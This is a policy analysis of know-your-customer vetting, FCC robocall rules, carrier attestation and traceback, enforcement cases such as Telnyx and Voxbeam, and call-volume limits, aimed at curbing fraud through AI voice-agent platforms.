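The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a draft proposal from the US telephone regulator, suggests that carriers collect at least a name, a physical address, a government identification number and a second phone number. In July 2026, the attorneys general of 50 US states and territories replied that this information would not identify malicious callers before they call (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], *Reply Comments of Fifty (50) State Attorneys General*, 2026). Their filing concerns phone carriers, but a platform could ask an operator the same questions.

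When the attorneys general tried to contact companies under investigation, they often found that the details those companies had filed with the regulator were false. They therefore want a carrier to understand the customer's business and check each answer the customer gives.

| What to establish | What the customer supplies | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone responsible can be reached | Phone numbers, street address, email at the company's own web domain | Call every number, look up the address, check that the domain works |
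| The company exists in law | Taxpayer number, formation documents, proof of good standing | Search government registers |
| Who is behind it | Everyone with 10% or more, parent companies, trade names of recent years | Search for past enforcement against the company and its owners |
| It has really traded | Trade shows, association membership, advertising, social media | Check whether the website's text and pictures come from other sites |
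| What it will do | Types of call, sample scripts, how it obtains consent | Compare the answers with its website and public materials |
| Why it needs a new supplier | Any suspension by another carrier, with the reason | Ask about other companies run by the same people |

Lowering the ownership threshold from 25% to 10% makes it harder for an owner to hide among partners. Five equal owners would each fall below 25%, but it would take eleven for each to fall below 10%. The lower threshold does not stop a business from submitting a false list of owners.

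The questions about scripts and consent matter most when a real company is calling unlawfully, because it would pass the identity checks. If it cannot explain how the people on its list agreed to be called, the platform learns that it may not have their consent, which identity documents would not show.

The attorneys general also report growing use of "shelf" or "aged" companies in the communications industry. Someone registers a company, leaves it inactive for some years and then sells it to a buyer who wants a registration date that suggests a long history. NAAG says the tactic is now almost as common in the industry as using shell companies to hide owners has been. The filing gives no counts, so this claim rests on the observations of experienced investigators. It is still a good reason not to treat an old registration date as evidence of honest trading.

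A new clinic and a shelf company may both have a website made last month and no record of trade shows or old advertisements, but the clinic says it is new. A platform should therefore check whether the history a company claims matches the traces it has left, and should not penalise a company just for being new.

Bank rules let a bank finish verifying a customer after the account opens. In their filing, the attorneys general want carriers to finish before then, and they warn that trial accounts let callers avoid the checks. Their rule is better for calls because an automated scam campaign can be over within days, before a week-long check is finished.

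They also think every business customer, not only the risky ones, should answer the full set of questions, because carriers and investigators disagree about who counts as high-risk and any business can change after it has passed an easy check. They would then monitor customers with warning signs more closely and check them more often. For everyone else, they consider a yearly review a reasonable baseline.

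NAAG treats warning signs as a reason to ask questions, which is the right use for them because some honest applicants show them too. The filing cites a list from Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities. The list includes a brand-new business expecting huge call volumes, pressure to sign quickly, refusal to speak on the phone and an unusual interest in how the checks work. It also includes free email addresses and recently made websites, which many honest small firms have. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are fraudulent, and a set of warning signs flags eight of them along with one in ten of the honest applicants. Of the 107 flagged applicants, 99 would be honest, so a platform that rejected everyone flagged would turn away about 12 honest operators for each fraudster.

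### How well bank checks prevent crime

NAAG calls it "indisputable" that stricter KYC would reduce illegal calls, but the evidence from banking is much less encouraging.

In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for others follow international identity rules. They posed as would-be clients and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The study dates from the early 2010s and tested company-formation firms rather than banks. It is still strong evidence that many firms may not follow an identity rule, because the researchers observed how firms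 responded to requests instead of asking about their policies.

Estimates of the effect on criminal money are lower still. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1% of the money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimates that the whole anti-laundering system has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances, and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered.

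Both figures count money that authorities took, so they leave out criminals who never got an account or had to pay someone else to open one. They also reflect much more than identity checks, including reports of suspicious payments and the police work that follows. They give good reason to doubt that KYC stops determined criminals, but they are weak evidence that it deters nobody. A proper test would compare similar banks with and without the checks, which regulators could hardly allow.

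A platform has a more modest aim than a bank regulator. It needs to make starting again cost a fraudster more than the fraud earns, but it does not need to recover money. Heiding and colleagues estimate that the profitable voice systems earn $1 to $3 an hour, so 100 lines running day and night would earn $2,400 to $7,200 a day. The fraudster loses that much for each day without an account, unless another platform takes the business.

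### Forged documents and borrowed names

A false identity costs little compared with those earnings. In 2024, 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, a website that sold realistic pictures of identity documents for $15. A 404 Media reporter used one to pass the identity check of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. A fraudster with 100 profitable lines would earn back $15 in three to nine minutes, so a check that consists of uploading a picture adds almost nothing to the cost of starting again.

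OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to show the physical document to their camera, and don't accept scans or screenshots. Customers also take a live selfie, which the system compares with the photograph on the document. These requirements make a bought picture of an ID harder to use. They are stricter than the bank rule for beneficial owners, which allows photocopies. No one outside the companies that run the checks knows how often forgers get past them, and image generators have improved considerably since 2024.

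Genuine documents can also hide who runs a company. Eight states sued the businessman John Spiller and his companies over billions of illegal robocalls, and a court order later barred him from the business. According to NAAG, Spiller then started at least four more companies, and at least two of them sent or routed illegal robocalls. One company named his stepfather, who had no experience in telecommunications, as its officer and owner. Spiller helped run it day to day and could sign on its bank account.

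The stepfather was a real person with real papers, so a forgery detector would not have helped, and a search for court orders against him would presumably have found nothing. The attorneys general argue that carriers could have discovered Spiller's role if they had checked properly. That is plausible for a carrier that asked about the owner's experience, spoke to the person running the company and found out who controlled its bank account, but doubtful for one that only collected the documents on the list. Interviewing the named owner about the planned calls might be more effective against borrowed names than requiring another certificate. Criminals can still avoid the interview by buying or renting an account that has already passed vetting.

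OpenAI's one-organisation rule gives some protection against borrowed identities. A relative or a paid stranger can still lend a name, but each can do it only once. The fraudster therefore has to keep recruiting people, any of whom may talk to the police.

### What the checks cost honest operators

Someone has to store the ID documents, and they can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. Anthropic leaves IDs and selfies with Persona, the outside company that runs its checks, and views them there when needed, such as to decide an appeal. This avoids a second copy on Anthropic's own systems, but it also means that one supplier holds documents from many companies' customers. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the IDs and selfies.

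Information collected to prevent fraud can later be used for other purposes. The rule proposed for US banks in November 2026 would confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. It would also stop banks from accepting, in place of a Social Security number, the individual taxpayer number that the tax authority gives to people who cannot get one. WilmerHale advises banks to proceed carefully, since future administrations or state authorities may examine whether they passed such information to immigration enforcement. A platform that copied all the bank rules would take on this dispute too, although an owner's immigration status has no bearing on whether an agent's calls are honest.

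Other honest customers fail verification because they lack an accepted ID. Banks must have a procedure for people who cannot show a current photo ID, and may verify them through databases or references. OpenAI accepts only physical IDs from its supported countries and territories, and it does not manually override failed results or give further details about the decision. Developers have complained on its user forum that a verification session expired or misread their document, that they could not start another, and that they were left with paid credits for models they could not use. These complaints do not show how common such problems are, but they illustrate how a mistaken rejection can harm a customer when no person can correct it.

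The attorneys general believe carriers can afford the checks, since they can use public records and don't need to hire a verification company. They also reject any exemption for small carriers, because illegal calls have often come through small ones and an exemption would send more of them there. That argument is convincing and applies to small platforms as well. The attorneys general give no figures to support their view of the cost. As a rough estimate, if phone calls, register searches and a look at the website take two hours of staff time at $40 an hour, the check costs $80 per operator. A clinic whose agent talks for 500 minutes a month would pay about $105 at ViKing's 2024 rate of 21 cents a minute, so the check would equal about three quarters of the first month's bill. For a campaign of 100,000 calls costing $38,500, the same $80 is 0.2%.

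So the full set of questions is a heavy burden mainly for small operators, who could do the least damage, and a light one for the customers who could do the most. A platform can get most of the benefit by letting small operators start with basic checks and a low limit on calls, then asking the remaining questions before it raises the limit. This conflicts with the attorneys general's wish for one procedure for everybody. They objected that businesses change after an easy check, but that objection is much weaker if the platform's software prevents the change until the operator has answered the remaining questions.

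Platforms could also save money by sharing checks. A US bank may rely on another financial institution's verification of a shared customer if the reliance is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises the other institution, and that institution certifies every year that it does the verification. Platforms have no such supervised partner. If one platform relied on another's checks without similar safeguards, a customer who got past one careless check would gain access to both.

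### KYC for cloud and computing providers

Some proposals place the duty further up the supply chain, with the companies that rent out computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known academic case for this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the US government. A provider can cut off rented computing power at any time, which it cannot do with a chip it has sold. The scheme would also close a gap in export controls, since a foreign company barred from buying advanced chips can often rent them.

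Egan and Heim wanted a threshold that exempts everyone who is not developing frontier models and that the government would adjust over time. A voice-fraud campaign would fall far below it because its operator trains no model and uses very little computing power.

The US Commerce Department proposed a broader duty in January 2024. US cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, would have to determine which customers are foreign and verify who they are. They would collect details including each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

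The two parts came from different presidential orders. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for the training reports, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The identity checks come from an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation left in place. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, so the proposal was not binding.

Even a final rule in that form would probably miss a firm that only rents an agent. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose, including operating systems and applications. An operator writes instructions for an agent, but the software belongs to the platform. The platform is the cloud provider's customer, so the provider would check the platform. If the platform were American, the provider would only need to establish that it was. A fraudster who builds a calling system from parts, as the ViKing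 team did, might rent a server directly, but the rule would apply only if the fraudster were a foreign customer.

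## How telephone regulators make carriers vet their callers

US carriers connect voice agents' calls to ordinary phones. To reduce illegal robocalls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires these carriers to know their customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes robocalls as calls from an automatic dialing system that deliver a prerecorded or artificial voice. An AI agent's synthetic speech can fit this description.

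Carriers must also vouch for the numbers their callers display, help investigators trace suspect calls, and register in a public database. If the FCC removes a carrier from the database, that carrier loses access to US phone networks. Some AI voice platforms count as carriers under these rules, so they have the same duties.

### The duty to know the caller

The originating carrier, which first puts a call on the network, must take "affirmative, effective measures" to prevent new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. These measures include knowing its customers and exercising due diligence, but the rule doesn't specify steps. In its draft proposal of April 2026, the FCC recalled telling carriers that they could comply in a number of ways, as long as they knew their customers and their measures actually restricted illegal calls. It also advised them to be cautious with customers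 who want to make a high volume of calls.

A bank, by contrast, has a federal list of details to collect. The looser rule for carriers lets them collect less information from a family with one phone line than from a call centre. But it leaves honest carriers unsure how much checking is enough, and carriers that earn money from every call have a reason to do very little.

A second rule covers calls that carriers accept from one another. A carrier must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the company handing it calls is not using it to bring a high volume of illegal calls into the country. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes tightening this rule, calls the duty know-your-upstream-provider, where "upstream" means closer to the caller.

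### How a carrier vouches for a number

Fraudsters often display a false number, such as the one printed on the back of a bank card. To make this harder, the FCC requires carriers to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which works in four steps:

1. The originating carrier creates a small digital record containing its own name, the number on display and an attestation, which is its statement of how well it knows the caller. It signs the record.
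2. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
3. The recipient's carrier checks the signature, which shows who vouched for the call.
4. That carrier can use the attestation, along with other evidence, to decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

The attestation has three levels.

| Level | What the carrier asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | A clinic calls from a number its own carrier gave it |
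| B | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | The clinic displays a number it got from another company |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller | A carrier passes on a call that arrived from abroad |

None of the levels certifies that the call is honest. A fraudster who opens an account and rents a number can receive an A because the number is not false. Numeracle, the caller-verification company, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A, but some of those attestations may be correct for this reason.

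Other data in the FCC proposal give better evidence of careless signing. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or a B. Every A was wrong, though a B could have been correct because a carrier that gives a B does not vouch for the number. Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for carriers, looked at calls from the first half of 2025 that displayed invalid numbers. Certain large carriers had given an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers to 57%. No caller can have a right to an invalid number, so these attestations were also wrong. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that used a cloned voice of President Biden and a false number.

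A carrier that supplies an AI platform's phone lines can identify the platform but may know nothing about its operators, so its attestation reveals little about who is calling. The FCC calls this a "knowledge gap" and has proposed that the company dealing directly with the caller choose the attestation. If that company is an AI platform, it would have to verify that each operator has the right to use the number its agent displays.

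### How investigators trace a call

The Industry Traceback Group, a body run by the phone industry and registered with the FCC, traces calls without relying on the displayed number. It asks the recipient's carrier which company handed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the originating carrier, which should be able to name the customer. Each carrier must answer within 24 hours.

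If four carriers handled a call and each took the full 24 hours allowed to answer a traceback request, the trace would take four days, and an automated campaign may be over by then. Unless carriers answer sooner, traceback is therefore more useful for stopping a repeat offender than for interrupting a first campaign.

A trace also depends on what the last company knows. In 2024, investigators looking into calls that impersonated a bank traced one to Axfone, a Czech carrier. Axfone gave its customer's name as "Tyler Perry", according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Voxbeam Telecommunications Inc* (2026). This is also the name of a famous American film director, so it is unlikely to have helped the investigators much. An AI platform at the end of a trace needs a record of which operator called which number at what time. It should keep that record even for operators that have turned on zero data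 retention, because answering a traceback requires a call log, though not a transcript.

### The Robocall Mitigation Database

Carriers must file a plan in the Robocall Mitigation Database describing how they vet customers and upstream carriers and what software they use to detect suspicious calls. They must also name their owners and affiliates, disclose recent robocall investigations, and promise to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. Carriers may accept calls directly from another carrier only if it appears in the database.

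Voxbeam, a Florida company that sells wholesale phone service to other carriers, admitted that it had not checked whether its customer Axfone was in the database, and Axfone had never been in it. Axfone had been a customer since 2012 but had sent no calls since November 2018. Its account became active again on 31 March 2025, and over three days Voxbeam passed on 60,873 of its calls to US numbers. Many of the calls displayed numbers belonging to Bank of America, Chase and other large institutions.

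Voxbeam blocked Axfone's calls to the United States just under 12 hours after the first traceback request arrived. The first four tracebacks concerned only a handful of calls, but Voxbeam later reported blocking more than 200,000 further attempts. It would have stopped the whole campaign if it had searched a public database on the first morning, a check that carriers can automate. Voxbeam says it now rejects calls from companies that are not in the database and watches for dormant accounts that become active again.

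In April 2026, the FCC proposed fining Voxbeam $4.5 million. That is $2,000 for each of the 2,250 calls the FCC had verified, or about $74 for each call that Voxbeam let through.

### Which duties reach an AI voice platform

The law broadly defines a voice service as one that connects to the public phone network and provides voice communication to an end user using ordinary US-style phone numbers. A platform that supplies an agent with a phone line and a number appears to fit this definition. A platform that only runs the agent, while the operator brings a line from a company such as Twilio, has a stronger argument that it sells software rather than a voice service.

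In July 2026, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* set out a reading that would weaken that argument. The FCC believes the definition already includes dialing platforms, cloud service providers and call centres if they provide voice communication using these numbers, whatever equipment they use and whether or not they control the numbers. It does not list AI agent platforms. The FCC presents this reading as a clarification of existing law but asked for comments on whether it is right, so a software-only platform cannot yet be sure whether the definition covers it.

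For a platform that does count as a voice provider, the duties differ according to how much of the phone service it runs.

| Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| File a plan in the database | Yes, even if the platform resells another carrier's lines |
| Answer tracebacks within 24 hours | Yes |
| Know its customers | Yes, where the platform originates the calls |
| Sign calls with an attestation | Only if it controls the necessary network equipment; otherwise the carrier behind it signs |

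The FCC enforced the first duty against Voximplant, a New York company whose products include tools for building AI voice agents, though the case had nothing to do with AI. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Voximplant, Inc* (2026), the company missed a February 2024 deadline to update its database filing, then missed two more deadlines in April and December. The FCC removed it from the database in August 2025, more than 17 months after the first deadline.

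Voximplant asked for reinstatement a week later but did not get a settlement, called a consent decree, until 8 July 2026. In the meantime, 20 tracebacks identified it as the originating provider. Some of those may have concerned calls made before the removal, but there were enough to suggest that other carriers did not cut it off completely.

The consent decree imposes no fine. It allows Voximplant back into the database once it has appointed a compliance officer and put a compliance plan into effect, and it spells out the customer checks that the general rule leaves open. For each business customer, Voximplant must obtain:

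- the legal name, place of formation, physical address and phone number, with records that confirm them;
- proof of good standing, no more than six months old when the customer places its latest order;
- a federal or other business registration number, if the customer has one;
- the type of goods or services, checked against a website, social media page or shop;
- the name of the person acting for the business and confirmation of that person's authority;
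- the customer's promise in the contract that no court or regulator has found it in breach of robocall laws.

These requirements cover much of what the state attorneys general want carriers to ask, but they omit the customer's owners, its call scripts and how it obtained recipients' consent. The decree relies on the customer's own account of past violations, although that account could be checked against public enforcement records.

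Each month, Voximplant must also report to the FCC every traceback and what it did in response. The main obligations last three years. If Voximplant breaks the terms and does not fix the problem after at least 14 days' notice, the FCC can remove it again without a hearing.

Removing a platform from the database affects every customer who uses its lines, including those that have done nothing wrong. A clinic that rented its appointment agent from the platform, for example, would have to find another supplier within days.

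### The Telnyx case

In February 2025, the FCC tried for the first time to fine a carrier, the internet calling provider Telnyx, for failing to know its customers. According to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025), two accounts opened with false details made about 1,800 calls on 6 and 7 February 2024. The calls, some of which reached FCC staff, played recorded messages purporting to be from a nonexistent FCC "Fraud Prevention Team".

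The FCC proposed fining Telnyx $4,492,500, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025). The law firm Roth Jackson wrote in *Vague Rules, Strictly Enforced* (2025) that this came to $2,500 per call, and objected that the FCC was multiplying one or two failures to check a customer by the number of calls that customer made.

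The notice was other carriers' first indication of what the FCC expected in practice. Telnyx had reported the fraud itself. Devine, Bagg and Smith concluded in *HWG LLP Client Advisory* that a carrier has to corroborate the details a customer provides, and that blocking the calls quickly does not protect it from liability.

*Notice of Apparent Liability* (Casem, 2025) contains the answer that Telnyx's lawyers sent to the FCC. They mainly argued that the rule requires effective measures and that the FCC had repeatedly said it did not expect perfection. If one fraudster's success proves a violation, they argued, a carrier is liable however careful it was. They also objected that the only precedent cited in the notice was a settlement published six months after the calls.

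The lawyers pointed out that Telnyx blocked about half of all attempted sign-ups and that only about 0.2% of its customers were ever the subject of a traceback. Telnyx closed the fraudulent customer's service within 17 hours, by which time 1,117 calls had connected.

These figures come from Telnyx itself and only partly support its case. Seventeen hours is fast compared with a four-day trace. Telnyx also blocked half of all sign-ups, but that figure doesn't show whether it refused the right customers. It attached customers' complaints about its checks to its defence. The complaints may well prove that the checks were strict, but they also suggest that the checks made things harder for honest applicants.

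Telnyx's argument that it lacked fair warning is stronger. A year later, the FCC's *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) set out to fill "the gap" between the existing rule and the rigorous checks needed to protect consumers. Having acknowledged that gap, the FCC will find it harder to argue that carriers should already have known what to do. Its best reply is that the rule did require carriers to know their customers, and Telnyx did not know who these two customers were.

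The case was still open at the end of 2025. TCPAWorld's *Telnyx Tells FCC to Back Off* (2025) reported that when another FCC document mentioned Telnyx alongside companies that had made billions of illegal calls, Telnyx asked the FCC to remove the reference and reminded it that a notice is not a finding. The notice had already led the Industry Traceback Group to suspend Telnyx's membership before any final decision, and Telnyx says it also lost significant business.

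Fines this large give a carrier good reason to check new customers. At the line charges the ViKing researchers paid in 2024, 1,800 calls would bring a phone company about $58. If one new customer in 10,000 led to a $4.5 million fine, the expected cost would be $450 per new customer, several times the $80 estimated earlier for a full set of checks. The same risk also gives the carrier a reason to turn away a small business that brings in a few dollars a month and has unusual paperwork.

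### Collecting the fines

A notice like the ones Telnyx and Voxbeam received only proposes a fine. The company can respond, and the FCC then decides whether to issue a final order. If the company refuses to pay, the FCC cannot collect the money itself, so the Justice Department has to sue in federal court, which considers the case from the beginning.

Telnyx also argued that the FCC may not decide such a case. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. FCC Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented from the Telnyx notice for this reason. The Supreme Court ruled on the FCC's fines in June 2026, and any final order against Telnyx or Voxbeam would have to follow that decision.

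The FCC had trouble collecting robocall fines long before these disputes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the agency had collected $6,790 of the $208 million in fines it had imposed since 2015. Most of those fines were against the callers, who had often hidden their money or had none. A carrier with an office, equipment and paying customers is easier to collect from, which is one argument for making carriers vet their callers, and it applies to AI platforms too.

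Removal from the database does not depend on the FCC collecting any money, because other carriers enforce it by blocking the removed carrier's calls.

### The proposals of 2026

The FCC proposed three sets of changes between April and July 2026. It also tightened access to phone numbers.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed customer checks, with penalties per call | April 2026 | Proposal |
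| Required checks on upstream carriers; stricter attestation | May 2026 | Proposal |
| Wider filing duties and easier removal from the database | July 2026 | Proposal |
| New certifications for direct access to phone numbers | November 2026 | Adopted |

The FCC still described the April and May measures as proposals in July, and there was no sign by early December that it had adopted them.

#### Checks on customers

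The April proposal would set a minimum list of details for carriers to collect from each new or renewing customer. For high-volume customers, the FCC asked whether carriers should also record the purpose of the calls and the internet address from which each call comes. Knowing the purpose would help to vet an AI platform's operators, but the address would often help less, because an agent's calls may come from the platform's servers no matter who the operator is.

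The FCC also asked whether carriers should keep these records for at least four years after a customer leaves, so that the records are available while the government can still bring a case. It asked whether carriers should have to recheck a customer's identity when calling patterns are unusual. This requirement would connect vetting to monitoring, which the present rule does only in general terms.

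The FCC proposed per-call penalties outright, rather than only asking whether to adopt them, and argues that they match the penalty to the harm. They would give carriers a strong reason to limit a new customer's calls, since a carrier that allows 100 calls on the first day risks a far smaller penalty than one that allows 100,000. The weakness, which Roth Jackson identified in the Telnyx case, is that two carriers that make the same mistake could face very different penalties, depending on how quickly their fraudulent customers dial.

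A safe harbour could soften this. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026), the FCC asked whether to protect carriers that use effective AI or other automated systems to check customers and prevent illegal calls. This would resolve Telnyx's complaint only if the FCC said in advance which systems count as effective. A carrier might also buy approved software and ignore warnings from other sources, such as a call from a bank whose number a customer is faking.

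#### Checks on other carriers

The FCC wants more exact rules for upstream carriers than for ordinary customers because there are far fewer of them. In April 2026 the database held 10,872 filings, while Americans had 471 million phone connections. Under the May proposal, a carrier would have to do five things before and during its dealings with an upstream carrier:

1. Collect information, including everyone who owns 10% or more, copies of the leaders' identity documents, bank details and whether another carrier has refused service.
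2. Review the company's database filing and any FCC enforcement action against it.
3. Verify the answers. This includes speaking to an owner or manager, looking for copied websites and fake staff photographs, and comparing the company with former customers who may have returned under a new name.
4. Monitor its calls with software and check regularly that it is still in the database.
5. Refuse or end service if the company is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls.

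The proposal would also remove the words "high volume" from the current rule, so carriers would have to act against all illegal calls. Carriers would get at least a year to prepare, then six months to review their existing upstream carriers.

If the FCC's broad reading of "voice service" holds, many AI voice platforms would be upstream carriers under this rule. The phone company supplying their lines would have to identify their owners, speak to their managers and try to find out how they vet operators. A platform with no real vetting could lose its lines even if regulators didn't know it existed. This may be the most important of the proposals for AI platforms, because the phone company can enforce it before any fraud takes place.

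#### Access to phone numbers

Carriers can get phone numbers directly from the national numbering system or through another company. In December 2025 the FCC applied the same disclosure rules to every internet-calling provider with direct access, including those that had received it under older rules. In November 2026 it adopted further rules requiring new national-security certifications from new and existing holders, Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reported. *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) reported that the agency also voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access.

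These rules will probably have little effect on a fraudster who rents an AI agent, because small callers get their numbers indirectly, as the ViKing team did. A proposal that the FCC (2026) adopted for comment in March would address this more directly by extending certification and disclosure requirements to every provider that receives numbers, directly or indirectly. It would also give regulators more information about what those providers do with the numbers.

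### Whether the system reduces illegal calls

On 2 September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed 14 more companies for failing to correct their database filings, and gave other carriers two days to start blocking them. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reported that the FCC blocked eight more in November, each for ignoring several traceback requests.

These 22 companies account for about 0.2% of the filings in the database. The FCC removed 14 of them in September for bad paperwork, and did not claim in its announcement that they had carried illegal calls. The November removals are better targeted, because a company that repeatedly refuses to say where its calls come from blocks an investigation, whether it keeps poor records or has something to hide.

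Removing a small number of companies could still matter if they carry a large share of illegal calls. David Frankel, who runs the conference-calling company ZipDX, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in his analysis, and 45 carriers for 90%. His sample may not represent all illegal calls, but if the pattern is roughly right, regulators would get more from investigating a few dozen companies closely than from correcting thousands of filings.

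In a similar effort, a joint task force of state attorneys general sent warning letters in August 2025 to 37 voice providers that it suspected of helping illegal robocalls reach the public. The task force reported that by December, 13 of them had lost their place in the database, 19 had stopped appearing in tracebacks and at least four had closed the accounts of high-risk customers. These results are encouraging because letters cost almost nothing, but they don't establish that the letters caused the changes. The FCC removed more than 1,000 companies from the database that August, and the task force had no comparison group of similar companies that received no letter.

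Industry groups have told the FCC that sanctioned providers reappear under new names, and the Industry Traceback Group has found clusters of providers that seem to have the same people behind them. The FCC is looking into whether some people file database entries for dummy companies to have replacements ready. In 6,689 filings, companies claim to have fully or partly adopted STIR/SHAKEN, according to the FCC, but only 2,143 companies are on the list of those authorised to sign calls. Shared authorisations may explain some of the difference, and the FCC has asked whether they do. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reported that the attorneys general have sent the FCC suggestions for improving the database.

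The total number of robocalls has not fallen much. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, before the present rules on knowing customers and signing calls took effect, and 52.8 billion in 2024, a drop of about 10%. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders, so illegal calls may have fallen by more or less than 10%. Robocalls might also have increased without the rules. Still, a system that reliably kept illegal callers off the network should have produced a much clearer drop.

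## Registration, volume limits and staged access for new operators

Some fraudulent operators get past identity checks and carrier rules. Platforms can limit how many people these operators reach by restricting what new accounts can do. A platform can cap the number of calls, approve the agent's script and the phone numbers it displays, review the first campaign, and hold a deposit. It can then relax these controls once the operator has a clean record.

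### Published starting limits

Companies limit either the number of calls an account can make per hour or day, or the number it can have in progress at once. A limit on simultaneous calls also limits the hourly total. At ViKing's average of 109 seconds per call, one line could complete about 33 calls an hour.

Twilio and Telnyx, two phone-service companies, set their limits by how much they know about the customer. On paid accounts upgraded from a trial since 3 February 2026, Twilio allows two simultaneous calls with no approved customer profile, three with an approved individual profile, and any number with an approved business profile. Telnyx's *Account Verification* lists four account levels: trial, paid, verified and enterprise. Adding a payment method moves a customer from trial to paid, and passing a business check moves it to verified. Telnyx's *Paid Account Privileges & Limitations*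 gives a limit of five simultaneous outbound calls.

Voice-agent platforms more often sell higher limits. Bland's *Pricing* lists 100 calls a day for new customers, with no payment card required, and 2,000 a day for $299 a month. Retell starts customers at 20 simultaneous calls and sells more through an online dashboard, but it also requires an identity check before the first outbound call. HighLevel, which sells marketing software with voice agents, allowed each business location 100 calls a day in January 2026, according to its *Voice AI Outbound Calling Compliance Checks*. A later guide, *Voice AI Outbound Calling*, lists a limit of 1,000.

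| Account | Published limit | Most calls in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Bland, free plan | 100 a day | 100 |
| HighLevel, January 2026 | 1 a minute, 100 a day | 100 |
| Twilio, no approved profile | 2 at once | about 400 |
| Telnyx, paid | 5 at once | about 990 |
| HighLevel, later guide | 10 a minute, 1,000 a day | 1,000 |
| Bland, $299 plan | 50 at once, 1,000 an hour, 2,000 a day | 2,000 |
| Retell, default | 20 at once | about 4,000 |
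| Twilio, approved business | 1 new call a second | 21,600 |

The last column is calculated as if every call lasted 109 seconds and the next one started immediately. Unanswered calls end sooner, so an account limited only by simultaneous calls could dial more people than the column shows.

When Twilio approves a business profile, the number of calls the customer can make in six hours rises from about 400 to 21,600. A shelf company that passed the check would get the whole increase at once. An intermediate limit for newly approved businesses would reduce the harm from a wrong approval.

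Total quotas can make trial accounts nearly useless for fraud. The trial described in Twilio's *Try out voice* includes 75 minutes of calls in total, enough for about 41 calls of ViKing's length. Telnyx lets trial accounts call only a number the customer has already verified.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each workspace or to a whole subscription. Retell applies its limit to each workspace, so an operator with five workspaces could run 100 calls at once. Customers can also temporarily run up to three times the limit for an extra 10 cents a minute, except in bulk campaigns. Vapi's *Understanding Call Concurrency* describes a single limit shared by all the organisations in a subscription, so an operator cannot raise its limit by adding organisations. On Vapi's older accounts, however, each organisation has its own subscription and its own limit.

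Telnyx plays a spoken notice before machine-generated voices on trial and paid accounts. The trial version begins "This is an automated call generated on the Telnyx platform" and includes a request to report abuse. This notice would spoil most attempts to pose as a bank but add only a few seconds and some awkwardness to an honest clinic's calls.

HighLevel also limits repeated calls to the same person. Its January guide allows one call a day and four in 14 days, which would have stopped the scammers on Voiso from calling the same person so often. The later guide no longer includes HighLevel's own check that recipients had agreed to be called. Customers had pushed for looser rules. In a request on HighLevel's feedback forum, *Enable global voice AI outbound calling without opt in restrictions*, one complained that users had to go to other platforms for AI cold calling. A platform with strict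 limits risks losing such customers, including honest ones, to competitors.

### Six hours of fraud under two caps

Suppose a fraudulent operator starts calling at noon and the platform closes its account at six. Each call reaches a different person, and everyone answers.

| | Cap of 100 calls an hour | Cap of 10,000 calls an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients reached | 600 | 60,000 |
| Lines needed | 3 | about 300 |
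| Cost of the calls at ViKing's prices | $231 | $23,100 |
| Profit at $1 to $3 per line per hour | $18 to $55 | $1,800 to $5,500 |

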